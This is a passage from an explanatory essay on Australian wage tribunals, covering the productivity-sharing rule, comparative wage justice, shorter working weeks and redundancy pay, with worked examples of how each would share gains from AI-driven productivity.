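| Prices only | 61.80 | 58.8% |
| Productivity only | 61.20 | 58.3% |
| Prices plus productivity | 63.04 | 60.0% |

The differences are small in one year but compound. Even the last rule only preserves the starting share, so it cannot raise a share that is already too low.

### The unions' case, 1959 to 1964

The economists Wilfred Salter and Eric Russell brought this rule to the Commission, which had taken over from the Court in 1956. They advised Bob Hawke, the advocate for the Australian Council of Trade Unions and later prime minister. As their colleague Geoff Harcourt recalls in *Sluggish Wages Growth*, they argued in 1959 that, with full employment, money incomes should rise by overall productivity growth plus inflation.

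They argued from fairness that labour and capital are complements across the whole economy. Workers and machines produce the extra output together, so both should share in it. Salter also thought a single national increase would be efficient, because paying by each industry's own productivity keeps declining industries alive and holds back growing ones. Harcourt (1997), in *Pay Policy, Accumulation and Productivity*, refines the measure for a trading country by adjusting productivity for any lasting change in export prices relative to import prices, and calls the result "effective productivity".

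Harcourt was a close friend of Russell's and an early supporter of the Accord, the later agreement between unions and the Labor Party, and he credits the two men with great influence over the basic wage. The decisions show a more reluctant tribunal. In 1959 the three judges favoured increases of 10, 15 and 20 shillings, and the judge who wanted 20 accepted 15 so that they could reach a decision. Two of the three refused to restore automatic adjustment. The unions next claimed 22 shillings, and the Commission awarded nothing. The New Zealand Press Association's *Australian Wages* reported, while the unions were preparing that claim, that it was mainly for productivity.

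In 1961 the unions claimed 52 shillings. They divided national output, adjusted for prices, by the number of wage and salary earners, and found that productivity had grown by about 2.6 per cent a year since 1952-53, but they claimed only 1 per cent a year to leave a margin for error. The employers did a similar calculation from 1949-50 with a different price adjustment. On their figures, the real basic wage had risen slightly more than productivity.

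The Commission said that nobody disputed workers' right to a share of productivity gains. The dispute was over whether those gains could be measured and whether workers had already received them. The Commission considered 1952-53 an abnormal year, so it preferred 1949-50 as the starting point and concluded that the 1960 basic wage already reflected productivity as far as anyone could tell. Its choice of starting year therefore largely settled the productivity claim. It then awarded 12 shillings, just enough to restore the purchasing power of the 1960 wage. The New Zealand Press Association's *Basic Wage Rise* reported that the increase affected about two million workers.

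The Commission also set up something close to the rule, which mattered more for the future. Each year it would assume that the basic wage should follow the new Consumer Price Index unless objectors showed why it should not. It would review productivity separately, every three or four years. Consumer prices hardly moved over the next two years, so the Commission left the basic wage unchanged at its 1962 and 1963 hearings.

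The 1964 hearing was the first real test, and the unions' claim was the rule with figures put in. The basic wage stood at 288 shillings. By the unions' reckoning it needed another 20 shillings to buy what it had bought in 1953, and productivity growth of 1 per cent a year since then came to 10.4 per cent:

$$(288 + 20) \times 1.104 = 340$$

The claim was for 52 shillings more than the existing wage. Part of the calculation used an old price index that the government's statistician had stopped publishing. Using the Consumer Price Index throughout would have reduced the claim to 31 shillings. Two judges favoured an increase of 20 shillings and two favoured 10. The law gave the president's side the decision, so the basic wage rose by 20 shillings, or about 7 per cent. The two judges who favoured 20 shillings said that productivity figures could rise or fall depending on the price index used,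 and that the Commission should not let such figures control its decisions.

The economists Richard Downing and Joe Isaac proposed a way to avoid this argument. According to *The Share of Wages in Income in Australia* (Nevile, 2016), a reprinted essay from the 1960s, they wanted the Commission to assume that productivity would grow by a little over 2 per cent a year, and to raise all award wages automatically by half a per cent every quarter, which compounds to 2.015 per cent a year. Nobody would need to measure last year's productivity, but the increases would be too large if productivity stalled and too small if it grew much faster than assumed.

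### The employers' total wage

According to Hawke (1968) in *Total Wage*, employers had their own productivity rule, under which wage increases should not exceed the estimated growth of national productivity in the coming year. Hawke argued against the employers before the Commission, but says he tried to keep this part of his analysis nonpartisan.

The employers' ceiling and the unions' rule allow the same increase when prices are stable, but they differ when prices rise. Under the employers' version ("productivity only" in the table above), labour's share falls to 58.3 per cent. Employers argued that if pay rose no faster than productivity, costs per unit would not rise, and neither would prices, but workers had to trust that firms would not raise prices anyway.

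The employers also wanted to replace the basic wage and margins with a single "total wage". The tribunal had adjusted the two parts at different times. In 1954 it raised margins to two and a half times their 1937 level, and in 1959 it raised them by another 28 per cent, on top of its increases in the basic wage. If it based increases in both parts on the same productivity figures, workers might receive the same gain twice, or miss it if the tribunal left it to the other hearing each time. The Commission could instead apply one percentage increase to a total wage.

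The Commission refused the total wage in 1964 and 1965, but the 1965 majority adopted much of the employers' reasoning. Fearing inflation, it dropped the presumption that pay should follow prices and judged that the economy could afford a 1.5 per cent rise. It increased each worker's margin by 1.5 per cent of their basic wage and margin combined, so a labourer without a margin got nothing.

In 1966 the Commission agreed to merge the basic wage and margins into a single total wage. Justice Wright reasoned that it had come to weigh the same evidence, on prices and national productivity, in setting both. The total wage took effect in mid-1967, when the basic wage made up about three-quarters of the average minimum rate for men under federal awards. That December the High Court unanimously rejected the unions' argument that the law required the Commission to fix a basic wage.

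Employers got the single wage but not the productivity ceiling. Justice Moore wrote in 1966 that the Commission should not try to enforce the theory that prices will hold steady if incomes rise no faster than productivity. "Action by the Commission alone could not achieve the desired result", he said, and no country with full employment had managed it. The Commission continued to weigh all the indicators, and its increases varied from $1 (10 shillings in the old currency) a week in 1967 to 6 per cent in 1970.

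### When the rule keeps prices stable

Suppose that firms set prices by adding a constant percentage to their labour cost per unit. Labour cost per unit grows by roughly $g - q$, because higher productivity offsets part of a wage increase, and prices grow at the same rate. If the tribunal sets this year's pay by last year's inflation, then

$$\pi_t = g_t - q = (\pi_{t-1} + q) - q = \pi_{t-1}$$

Under the rule, inflation this year equals inflation last year, so prices stay stable only if they are already stable. Several things can disturb this result.

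Nevile shows that when wages follow productivity, and trade prices and indirect tax rates don't change, prices are stable if and only if profits stay proportional to wages, which means that labour's share stays constant. If firms widen their margins, prices rise, and wages rise with them at the next adjustment. Whether labour's share had been constant was disputed. Hawke told the Commission that, leaving out farming and mining, it had fallen from 65 per cent in 1953-54 to 61 per cent in 1963-64. Hall, writing in the Australian Financial Review, left out more industries and found that it had risen from 64.8 to 65.1 per cent.

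Export and import prices also have to move together. If more expensive imports add 2 per cent to consumer prices while Australian firms' own prices stay the same, the rule still raises wages by the extra 2 per cent. In the example above, labour's share would rise from 60 to 61.2 per cent, and firms trying to restore their margins would start another round of inflation. Harcourt's effective productivity would subtract a lasting loss from import prices. He admits that this is hard to measure under floating exchange rates, because speculation can move them for long periods.

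Finally, actual pay has to rise in step with awards. If firms each year give their workers one percentage point more than the award increase, which is known as wage drift, inflation rises by one point every year. Starting from stable prices, it would reach 5 per cent after five years. In late 1964 men in private firms earned about $1.29 an hour, while the average minimum award rate was 99 cents, according to the Australian Bureau of Statistics. Some of the difference came from overtime and bonuses, and the two figures cover slightly different groups. The gap does harm only if it widens. The Commission could raise the minimum, but it could not stop employers short of skilled workers from paying more, and by the 1974 wage surge it had little control over drift.

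### Two versions without a tribunal

General Motors and the United Automobile Workers wrote a similar rule into a private contract. The company's president, Charles E. Wilson, proposed it in 1948, and a five-year agreement extended it in May 1950. Hourly pay moved every three months with the official consumer price index. It also rose by 4 cents each year, roughly 2½ per cent of average pay, as an "annual improvement factor". Wilson based this increase on the long-run growth of productivity in the American economy rather than at GM.

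GM's contract fixed the annual increase in advance, much as Downing and Isaac later proposed, so neither side had to argue about the starting year or last year's productivity. GM got five years largely free of strikes and kept control over investment and the size of its workforce. It could afford the bargain partly because it sold nearly half of the cars Americans bought and could pass higher costs on to customers. Workers elsewhere benefited only if their employers copied the contract. In 1982, when GM was losing sales to Japanese carmakers, the union gave up the annual improvement factor.

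Since 1972, Singapore's National Wages Council, which represents the government, unions and employers, has issued national guidelines each year recommending pay increases. The guidelines do not bind private employers, but the government usually accepts them and, as a large employer, can set an example.

The council has used productivity differently from the Australian unions. From 1979 it recommended large pay increases to push firms out of low-wage manufacturing. Labour costs grew faster than productivity, and after the 1985 recession the council called for restraint while the government cut employers' compulsory contributions to workers' savings accounts. Its guidelines then called for lasting pay increases to lag behind productivity growth. Followed literally, this advice would reduce labour's share of income. Holding pay behind productivity can protect exports and jobs, but it does not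 pass the whole productivity gain on to workers.

### The rule in the worked economy

With prices unchanged, the rule gives the same total for wages in both cases.

| | Lagging-pay case | Lost-jobs case |
|---|---|---|
| Workers with a job | 100 | 50 |
| Pay before the rule | 60 | 120 |
| Pay under the rule | 120 | 240 |
| Total wages | 12,000 | 12,000 |
| Income of owners | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| Labour's share | 60% | 60% |
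| Income of each person without a job | – | 0 |

In the lagging-pay case, the rule doubles pay because output per worker has doubled. The owners still receive 8,000, twice what they had before AI. This outcome depends on firms keeping all 100 workers at the higher wage.

The rule also works when prices fall. If AI doubles output and prices halve, the two changes cancel out and the wage stays at 60, whereas indexing it to prices alone would have halved it.

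The base year matters as much as it did in 1961. If the tribunal first sat after AI had doubled output and used that year as its base, pay would stay at 60 and labour's share at 30 per cent. To share the gain, the tribunal would have to measure productivity from a year before AI arrived.

If productivity rose suddenly, pay tied to an assumed rate of growth would rise much too slowly. At half a per cent a quarter, pay would take nearly 35 years to double. After ten years it would have reached only 73, and labour's share would be 37 per cent if output stayed at 20,000. GM's fixed 4 cents would have had the same problem. A tribunal would need measured figures and frequent reviews, which would bring all the arguments over statistics that Downing and Isaac hoped to avoid.

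In the lost-jobs case, output per employed worker quadruples, so the rule sets pay at four times the original 60. The 50 people still in work receive the entire increase, and each of their jobs now costs employers twice as much, which gives firms more reason to replace them.

A tribunal could avoid this by dividing output by everyone who used to work, not just those who still do. In 1961 the unions calculated productivity both per wage earner and per head of population, and the two figures were similar enough that choosing between them seemed a technical matter. In the lost-jobs case the two measures differ widely. Output per person in the original workforce has only doubled, so the rule gives a wage of 120, which the 50 employed workers already have. Employing them costs no more, but labour's share stays at 30 per cent and the people without work still have no income.

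## Spreading gains from fast-growing industries to the rest

The prices-plus-productivity rule uses a national average, and few industries are close to it. According to Lowe's *Labour-Productivity Growth and Relative Wages*, a 1995 study from the Reserve Bank of Australia, output per hour in Australian communications grew by almost 8 per cent a year between 1978 and 1994, while in hotels, hairdressing and similar services it fell by 0.8 per cent a year. If pay had followed each industry's own productivity, hairdressers would have gained nothing in 16 years. Australian tribunals spread the gains more widely, partly by awarding national increases and partly by copying increases from one award into others.

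### From the metal trades to other awards

Wage gains spread between industries mainly through margins, the payments for skill on top of the basic wage. A submission by the unions' national council, the ACTU (2018), quotes Higgins's principles, including that a margin should preserve the customary gap between labourers and tradesmen.

Judging how much skill a job took was difficult, so the tribunal compared it with a job it had already judged, usually that of the metal trades fitter, who assembled and repaired machinery. In 1921 Higgins gave fitters a margin of 36 shillings, which restored the Harvester ratio of three-sevenths of the basic wage. A year later Powers cut it to 24 shillings to bring it into line with other awards, so comparison could also lower pay. When the Court raised the fitter's margin to 75 shillings in 1954, The Press's *Higher Margins For Skilled Workers* (1954) reported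 to New Zealand readers that the decision would probably affect skilled workers all over Australia.

This practice became known as comparative wage justice. Green, in *The 'Death' of Comparative Wage Justice in Australia*, defines it as setting pay by the content of the work and by fair comparison with similar work in the same industry and in others. An increase typically spread in three steps:

1. Metal unions pressed large employers one after another until enough of them had conceded. *Administered Flexibility*, a study of the metal industry award, calls this whip-sawing.
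2. The unions then asked the tribunal to extend the increase to metalworkers who had less bargaining power.
3. Unions in other industries asked for the same increase for comparable jobs.

Pay increases could spread even if they did not come from higher productivity. In 1967 the Commission reviewed how metalworkers' jobs had changed and raised pay for tradesmen only, according to the Australian Society for the Study of Labour History's *Skill and Fines and ‘Rock and Roll’*. Hamilton records that this left the labourer's rate at 54 per cent of the fitter's, down from the usual 70 to 80 per cent, and that other awards quickly followed. In December 1981 a metal industry agreement raised rates by 23 per cent, and that increase also spread.

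Comparative wage justice never made pay fully uniform. In 1987 the lowest rate in the metal award for New South Wales was $256.80 a week, while a cook on a sheep or cattle station could earn as little as $198.83. Two years later the Commission tried to make the system more consistent by expressing pay for other jobs as a percentage of the tradesperson's rate. For example, a storeman or a driver of a medium-sized truck was to get 88 to 92 per cent.

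The Commission was stricter about what could justify an increase. In a 1966 case over the carmaker General Motors-Holden's and a 1970 case in the oil industry, it refused to base award pay on one firm's profits or productivity. In 1991 it still described sharing productivity gains "on a national, rather than an industry or an enterprise, basis" as a long-established principle.

### Why Salter wanted one national increase

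Salter, the economist who helped prepare the unions' 1959 case, thought this principle also made the economy more productive. He began by asking why firms keep old machines running when much better ones are available. The owner of an old plant has already paid for it, so it is worth running as long as sales cover wages and other operating costs. A firm will build a new plant only if it expects sales to cover those costs plus the cost of construction and a normal profit.

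Suppose an old plant makes 75 units per worker, a new one makes 150, and building the new one adds 0.50 to the cost of each unit.

| | Pay of 60 | Pay of 90 |
|---|---|---|
| Old plant: labour cost per unit | 0.80 | 1.20 |
| New plant: labour cost per unit | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| New plant: full cost per unit | 0.90 | 1.10 |

If firms compete, they keep building new plants until the price falls to the new plant's full cost. When pay is 60, that price is 0.90, and the old plant stays open. When pay is 90, the price is 1.10, and the old plant loses money on every unit, so it closes. This assumes higher wages don't make new machines more expensive. The old plant's workers can then move to plants where each produces twice as much.

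Letting the old plant keep paying 60 because it could not afford 90 would keep it open and its workers there. Making the new plant pay extra because it was prosperous would discourage firms from building more like it. In a passage reprinted in Harcourt's *The Systemic Downside of Flexible Labour Market Regimes*, Salter called the argument based on inability to pay "extremely dangerous" in the long run and the one based on prosperity equally so. He was objecting to setting wages by an industry's capacity to pay, whereas the tribunal looked at the capacity of the whole economy.

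Salter did not want pay to be identical everywhere. He wrote that growing industries might need to offer above-average wages to attract workers, though their wages need not rise faster than wages elsewhere. He also assumed high investment and workers who could change industries easily, and his conclusions about productivity depended on full employment.

Harcourt reports a criticism from the economist Bryan Hopkin, who pointed out that industries with low productivity are not necessarily in decline. For example, people will want haircuts however slowly hairdressers' productivity grows, so uniform pay will mostly make haircuts more expensive.

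### Two industries in the worked economy

Suppose the 100 workers in the example economy are split equally between software and hairdressing, and every unit of output sells for 1. AI raises output per software worker from 100 to 300, while each hairdresser still produces 100. At the old prices, total output doubles from 10,000 to 20,000, so the prices-plus-productivity rule doubles everyone's pay from 60 to 120.

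| | Software | Hairdressing |
|---|---|---|
| Workers | 50 | 50 |
| Output per worker, before and after | 100, then 300 | 100, then 100 |
| Labour cost per unit at pay of 60, before AI | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Labour cost per unit at pay of 120, after AI | 0.40 | 1.20 |
| New price, if labour stays at 60% of the price | 0.67 | 2.00 |

Labour cost per unit falls by a third in software and doubles in hairdressing. If prices change in proportion, total sales are worth 20,000 and labour's share is still 60 per cent. A worker who spends half their wage on software and half on haircuts could previously buy 30 units of each, and can now buy 90 units of software and 30 haircuts. Hairdressers gain as much as software workers because software is now cheaper relative to their pay.

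If each industry set wages by its own productivity, software workers would get 180 and hairdressers 60. Total wages would again be 12,000, but software workers would receive the whole increase.

Comparative wage justice could produce a third result. Suppose software workers win 180 because their productivity has tripled, and the tribunal then gives hairdressers the same. Total wages would be 18,000, or 90 per cent of output at the old prices. If firms raised prices to restore their margins, software would cost 1 and a haircut 3. A wage of 180 would then buy 90 units of software and 30 haircuts, the same as 120 bought before. Copying an increase from the leading industry therefore spreads a real gain only if the increase is close to the national average. Unions could also answer each other's increases with new claims, which later helped bring the system down.

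### Sweden's version

Sweden pursued equal pay for equal work without a tribunal. From the 1950s until 1983 its main union confederation and the national employers' association negotiated pay centrally. Two of the confederation's economists, Gösta Rehn and Rudolf Meidner, argued that workers doing the same job should earn the same however profitable their firm was. Firms that could not afford the common rate would have to modernise or close. This was close to Salter's reasoning, with the addition that the government would help those firms' workers to retrain and move. Export manufacturers' productivity set the pace, as Green notes, and pay in services and other domestic industries followed.

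Sweden's system was also stricter than Australia's, because Swedish unions held back their claims against the most profitable firms, while Australian awards set only a minimum. *Wage Dispersion and Labour Market Institutions* (Coelli, Fahrer and Lindsay 1994), another Reserve Bank study, cites OECD estimates from 1986 of how much an industry's pay rose when the value of its output per worker rose by 1 per cent. Pay rose by 0.26 per cent in the United States, 0.21 in Japan and only 0.03 in Sweden. The paper's own data show that average pay still varied much less between Swedish industries in the 1980s than between Australian or American ones, though some of that could reflect a different mix of jobs.

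Holding pay down left the most productive firms with unusually large profits, which is one reason Swedish unions later proposed wage-earner funds that would own company shares. Central bargaining began to break up in 1983, when some unions and employers started to negotiate industry by industry.

### What the Reserve Bank's studies found

Coelli and colleagues used national accounts from 14 rich countries, each divided into about ten industries. They measured pay as total compensation per employee, which includes anything employers paid above the award. When comparing pay with productivity, they left out government, finance and community services, because statisticians often assumed that output per worker there never changed. They tested whether pay in each remaining industry rose relative to the national average when its productivity did.

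If awards had kept relative pay fixed, the correlation in Australia would have been about zero. From 1975 to 1990 it was 0.46, compared with 0.77 in the United States and a median of 0.36 across the 13 countries with suitable data. The paper concluded that Australian wages were more flexible than most people thought. This means the gains were not fully spread, because workers in the more productive industries kept some of them as higher relative pay.

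Lowe found less of this over a longer span, from 1978 to 1994. Across 11 Australian industries, an industry's productivity growth was only weakly related to the change in its relative pay. It was much more closely related to the change in pay measured against the price of what the industry sold. Prices in mining, where productivity grew quickly, rose by 4.2 per cent a year from 1978-79 to 1992-93, or about 78 per cent in total. Prices in recreation and personal services rose by more than 8.5 per cent a year, or more than 200 per cent in total. Lowe's explanation, much like the two-industry example, is that slow productivity growth in hairdressing makes haircuts more expensive but does not permanently hold down hairdressers' pay.

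The two results are compatible if a productive industry pays more for a while and the difference fades as workers move. But neither study can show that the tribunal caused wages to even out, because workers changing jobs would eventually even them out under any system. Lowe also discusses a flaw in his data. If statisticians miss an improvement in a service, they record too little productivity growth and too much inflation, which by itself creates the pattern he found. He thought this had happened in finance.

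The third study, the Reserve Bank of Australia's *Can Wage-setting Mechanisms Affect Labour Market Reallocation and Productivity?* (2023), tested whether awards help or hinder the movement of workers to more productive firms. It used tax records for almost every Australian firm outside finance, education, health and public administration. It measured how well a firm's productivity relative to its industry predicted growth in its workforce over the next year, and whether this link weakened when more of the industry's workers were on awards. The main version used about 590,000 observations.

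In an industry with average award use, employment grew 6.4 percentage points a year faster at high-productivity firms than at low-productivity ones. If the share of workers on awards rose by 5 points, roughly the average increase from 2010 to 2018, the gap fell to 5.9 points. Including data from 2008 roughly halved the effect, which was then no longer statistically significant. In a second test, the link between a firm's productivity and its pay was about a third weaker at firms where everybody was on an award.

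This is evidence against Salter's view that uniform pay speeds up the movement of workers, but it is a weak test because his argument requires a common wage high enough to put pressure on inefficient plants. Awards in the 2010s were minimum rates that many firms exceeded. If an award is too low to close a weak firm, and better firms pay the same rate, workers have little reason to move. The Reserve Bank of Australia also does not claim to know why award use rose. It raises the possibility that employers had gained bargaining power and were cutting pay down to the award, which could slow movement whatever the level of the award.

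### Workers priced out of jobs

The main objection to uniform increases is that some workers produce too little for anyone to employ them at the common rate. In the two-industry example, hairdressing survives only if customers will pay twice as much. If the second industry made clothes that Australians could import at a price of 1, each worker would produce clothes worth 100 but cost 120 to employ, and the factories would close.

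Coelli and colleagues model this objection with a shift in demand from manufacturing to services. When pay can adjust, it falls in manufacturing and rises in services, and total employment stays the same. If pay is fixed, manufacturers lay workers off and service firms cannot attract more workers at the old wage, so total employment falls. They had no estimate of the size of the loss, and thought it could be small unless it also slowed economic growth.

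Australia's experience in the 1980s gives the objection some support. Between 1984 and 1991, hours worked in recreation and personal services rose by 40 per cent, while output per hour fell. Lowe attributes part of this to pay falling relative to the industry's prices, which made it worthwhile to hire people who produced less than existing staff. A large uniform pay rise would probably have prevented some of that hiring.

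The best reply is that displaced workers can move. Coelli and colleagues assumed that they could not, which rules out Salter's mechanism. The Reserve Bank's 2023 article also cites Dustmann and colleagues (2022) for the possibility that a high common wage makes weak firms shed workers, who then find jobs at better firms. Relative pay may not need to change much to guide workers between industries. Across the 14 countries, the average correlation between an industry's relative pay and its employment was only 0.02, although shifts in supply and demand could obscure a stronger link.

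AI could weaken this reply, because the growing industry may not need the workers. In the example, software output per worker has tripled, so the industry has to sell three times as much to keep its 50 workers. If sales only double, it needs 33, and the other 17 would have to find work in hairdressing, where each worker now costs twice as much to employ. Retraining on the Swedish model would help only if employers somewhere were hiring at the common rate.

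### When prices do not fall

Hairdressers share in the gain because software gets cheaper, which depends on competition. Salter thought similar forces would operate in industries with a few large firms, though perhaps less strongly. Harcourt was more worried. He and Peter Kenyon had argued that dominant firms set their profit margins to pay for the investment they plan, so a firm whose costs fall may keep its prices up. An AI company with ambitious building plans would have a motive to do this. High prices also let older plants survive, which undermines the other half of Salter's argument. Harcourt suggested in 1997 that international competition had reduced this problem, but it could return if a few firms control the best AI models.

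Suppose that software firms pay 120 but still charge 1, while haircuts rise to 2 as before. If software firms sell all their output, the result is:

| | Software price falls to 0.67 | Software price stays at 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Total sales | 20,000 | 25,000 |
| Total wages | 12,000 | 12,000 |
| Income of software owners | 4,000 | 9,000 |
| Labour's share | 60% | 48% |
| What a wage of 120 buys | 90 software, 30 haircuts | 60 software, 30 haircuts |

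Workers are still better off than before AI, but software owners' income has risen from 2,000 to 9,000. If the tribunal applied the prices-plus-productivity rule again, pay would rise to 150, because the average price of output is now 25 per cent higher, then to 165, and eventually towards 180. Labour's share would return to 60 per cent if software firms kept charging 1. If they raised their price in step with wages, the share would stay at 48 per cent and inflation would continue.

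A tribunal could instead set higher pay at the software firms alone. Raising it from 120 to 180 would move 3,000 from owners to workers, but only to the 50 who work there, and it would discourage the firms from hiring.

If the software firms are in Australia but foreigners own them, the tribunal can still set their wages, though the profits go abroad. If Australian firms rent AI from a foreign supplier, there is less to share. If the supplier charges 5,000 a year, half of the extra output, the income left in Australia is 15,000 at the old prices, and the rule gives pay of 90 instead of 120. Tribunals have no authority over the supplier's charges. Harcourt's measure of effective productivity would at least show this loss, because it subtracts a lasting rise in import prices from the gain available for wages.

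In the lost-jobs case, cheaper software would help people who live on savings, a pension or a partner's wage, but not people with no income.

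## Shorter hours and compensation for lost jobs

A tribunal can also give workers their gain as leisure, by shortening the working week without changing weekly pay. Each hour then costs the employer more, as it would after a wage rise. Australia's federal tribunal shortened the standard week three times in the twentieth century. The last column shows how much hourly pay has to rise to keep weekly pay the same.

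| Decision | Standard week | Cut in hours | Rise in hourly pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1927 | 48 to 44 | 8.3% | 9.1% |
| 1947 | 44 to 40 | 9.1% | 10.0% |
| 1983 and 1986 | 40 to 38 | 5.0% | 5.3% |

### The 44-hour week

When the Amalgamated Engineering Union claimed a 44-hour week in 1926, clerks, shearers, builders and several other groups already worked less than 48 hours, and New South Wales and Queensland had legislated for 44 in manufacturing. According to the judgments in the Arbitration Court's *Amalgamated Engineering Union and J. Alderdice & Company Pty. Ltd. and Others* (1927), the unions argued that modern machinery could meet the community's needs in 44 hours, and that employers would recover most of the lost output by improving their methods. The employers replied that 48 hours harmed nobody's health, so more leisure was a luxury, and that a country with large foreign debts could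 not afford to produce less.

Chief Judge Dethridge found little useful evidence from places that had tried a 44-hour week. British employers had wrongly predicted disaster when their working day fell to ten hours and then to nine, but he gave this little weight because Britain had then led the world in industry. He was persuaded instead by the fact that engineering workers who resented being refused the shorter week had slackened. He thought further slackening would largely cancel out the output of the extra four hours.

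Justice Beeby relied more on statistics. Engineering works had tripled the value of their output between 1910-14 and 1920-25, from £7.5 million to £22.8 million a year, with only 36 per cent more workers. He also found that manufacturing had kept growing in the states with shorter hours. This evidence was weak because the figures included a good deal of inflation and New South Wales had a 44-hour law for only part of the later period. He estimated that shorter hours would at first add 6 to 8 per cent to wage costs in transport and public utilities. He noted that only about 30 per cent of engineering work faced foreign competition.

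The Court granted the claim by two votes to one in February 1927. Justice Lukin dissented because he thought Australian manufacturers could not survive the extra cost. Dethridge had found no excessive profits in engineering, so he expected the public to pay for most of the change through higher prices. The Court demanded no formal concession from the unions, although Beeby urged them to accept payment by results.

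Dethridge also refused to shorten the week for everyone. He reasoned that an equal week was unfair if some jobs were more exhausting or monotonous than others, so only industries with conditions like those in engineering had an equal claim. The 44-hour week therefore spread slowly, and the depression delayed it further. Sheet metal and timber workers were still on 48 hours in 1934, according to the Fair Work Commission. The Court declared 44 hours the general standard only in August 1939, according to *Week of 44 Hours* on Papers Past.

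### The 40-hour week

The printing union applied for a 40-hour week in October 1945, and the Court turned the case into an inquiry covering most industries. The Court sat for 108 days, heard more than 200 witnesses and lost two of its five judges to illness and death. The federal government and four of the six states supported the unions. In October 1946 the judges announced that they approved of a 40-hour week in principle, leaving only the question of when to introduce it.

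The estimates of its cost, set out in the Arbitration Court's *Standard Hours Inquiry, 1947* (1947), were fairly close on output and far apart on prices:

| | Government statistician | Employers' witnesses |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of national output | up to 5% | 5.5 to 6% |
| Rise in prices | up to 4% | 9% within two or three years |

Output would fall by less than the 9 per cent cut in hours because the decision did not affect farms, coal mines or the many workplaces already on 40 hours. The Court preferred the government's figures, partly because the government's witnesses were not partisan and had helped to collect the data. It also thought industry would soon recover the loss, since productivity had been growing about 2 per cent a year. At that rate, a 5 per cent loss takes about two and a half years to make up. The judges cited New Zealand, where output had risen after parliament introduced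 a 40-hour week in 1936. But New Zealand was then recovering from the depression, and its output would probably have risen anyway.

The employers objected mainly to the timing. They submitted a 46-page list of goods in short supply, and houses were desperately scarce. The judges replied that full employment always brings shortages, and that an economy can best absorb a new cost during a boom. Counsel for the employers also claimed that the Court had fixed the right division of national income in 1937, when it added the "prosperity" loading, and that workers had since gained more than productivity justified. The judges rejected this argument, saying that there was no "just" division between capitalists and workers, and that nobody could have worked it out if there had been.

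The Court expected much of the population to bear the cost of shorter hours through higher prices. Indexation did not cover margins, so skilled workers would pay for part of their own leisure. People on fixed incomes would also lose, as would farmers, who sold at world prices and could not pass on higher costs. But export prices had more than doubled since before the war, and the Court thought farmers could afford the higher costs.

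In return, the Court expected people to work the full 40 hours. Awards were to let employers deduct pay for unauthorised absences, and the judges thought stricter timekeeping alone might recover much of the lost output. Awards also let employers ask for reasonable overtime, so some workers took the gain in money instead. A worker who worked 44 hours, with the last four paid at time and a half, earned 15 per cent more than before.

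The new week began in January 1948. The Court kept it when it ended wage indexation in 1953, although employers had asked for longer hours.

### The 38-hour week

The Commission rejected further reductions in hours in the 1970s, so unions campaigned industry by industry. The metal industry's pay agreement of December 1981 also introduced a 38-hour week, and other industries followed.

In September 1983 the Commission set rules, reproduced by the Fair Work Commission, for these agreements. It would approve a 38-hour week only if the employer did not oppose it and the Commission was satisfied that changes in work practices covered as much of the cost as possible. It would refuse a week shorter than 38 hours, even if the union offered to cover the entire cost. In 1986 it agreed to impose 38 hours on unwilling employers but kept the other conditions. Many workplaces kept the eight-hour day and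 gave each worker one day off every four weeks, which let employers stagger the absences and keep machines running.

In 1927 and 1947 the tribunal granted shorter hours in the hope that people would work better, but did not require it. After 1983 workers first had to offset the cost by giving up existing practices. If these offsets covered the full cost, employers paid nothing for the shorter week, and it did not increase workers' share of income.

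Parliament later wrote the 38-hour week into the Fair Work Act 2009, which also lets employers require reasonable additional hours. The standard has not fallen since, although output per hour has risen a great deal.

### The redundancy case of 1984

Shorter hours do little for workers who have already lost their jobs. In 1984 the Commission decided the Termination, Change and Redundancy case, a test case brought by the ACTU on what employers owed workers they no longer needed. The Australian Industrial Relations Commission, as the tribunal was later renamed, described the resulting standard award clause as covering notice, severance pay and consultation over organisational change.

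The clause worked in stages:

1. Once an employer had made a "definite decision" on a major change in technology, production or organisation that was likely to have significant effects on staff, it had to tell the affected workers and their unions. Significant effects included dismissals, retraining and changes to hours.
2. It had to discuss those effects with them, give them the relevant information in writing, and promptly consider their proposals for avoiding or reducing the harm.
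3. If it still dismissed people, it had to give one to four weeks' notice, depending on service, with an extra week for workers over 45 who had been there at least two years.
4. Workers with at least a year's service then received severance pay, up to a maximum of eight weeks.

The Commission regarded severance pay as compensation for the hardship of losing a job and for entitlements that a worker could not take to the next job, such as accumulated sick leave. It did not intend the payment mainly as income during unemployment.

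Employers had to consult only after they had made a decision. Unions could therefore argue about how to introduce a machine, but the clause gave them no say in whether to buy it. In 1997 the Commission cut the clause back, and unions blamed John Howard's government for removing consultation from awards. Awards now contain a consultation clause again, and the duty still begins only once the employer has made a "definite decision".

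By 2004 many state standards were more generous than the federal one, as Bartier Perry's *New redundancy benefits for federal award employees* (2004), a law firm's note, explains. The unions asked for a maximum of 16 weeks. According to the ACTU, people made redundant were out of work for 22 weeks on average, and a quarter of them had received less than a day's notice. The Commission granted 16 weeks in a decision that, as ACTU (2004) announced, would apply in a country where about 200,000 people lost their jobs this way each year. Parliament later wrote the new scale into the Fair Work Act:

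| Years of continuous service | Weeks' pay, 1984 | Weeks' pay now |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 to 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 to 3 | 6 | 6 |
| 3 to 4 | 7 | 7 |
| 4 to 5 | 8 | 8 |
| 5 to 6 | 8 | 10 |
| 6 to 7 | 8 | 11 |
| 7 to 8 | 8 | 13 |
| 8 to 9 | 8 | 14 |
| 9 to 10 | 8 | 16 |
| 10 or more | 8 | 12 |

The entitlement drops after ten years because workers with that much service usually also receive long service leave, a separate payment.

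The scale excludes casual workers, apprentices, people whose fixed-term contracts have run out, and most employees of firms with fewer than 15 staff. The Commission extended severance pay to small firms in 2004, on a shorter scale, but parliament restored the exemption the following year.

### Disputes over AI job cuts

Consultation has legal force mainly because of unfair dismissal law. Employees cannot claim that a "genuine redundancy" was unfair, but a redundancy counts as genuine only if the employer no longer needs anyone to do the job, has followed any consultation clause that applies, and could not reasonably have redeployed the worker. In a 2018 case, the oilfield services company Baker Hughes failed this test because it had not seriously considered an employee's own proposal for redeployment (Finlaysons, *Inadequate consultation led to unfair dismissal appeal*, 2018).

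However, failing to consult does not automatically make a dismissal unfair. In a retail case summarised in Mondaq's *Five employment law cases that shook the world*, the redundancy was not genuine because the employer had not consulted as the award required. The tribunal held that the dismissal would be unfair only if the error was serious or undermined the reason for the dismissal.

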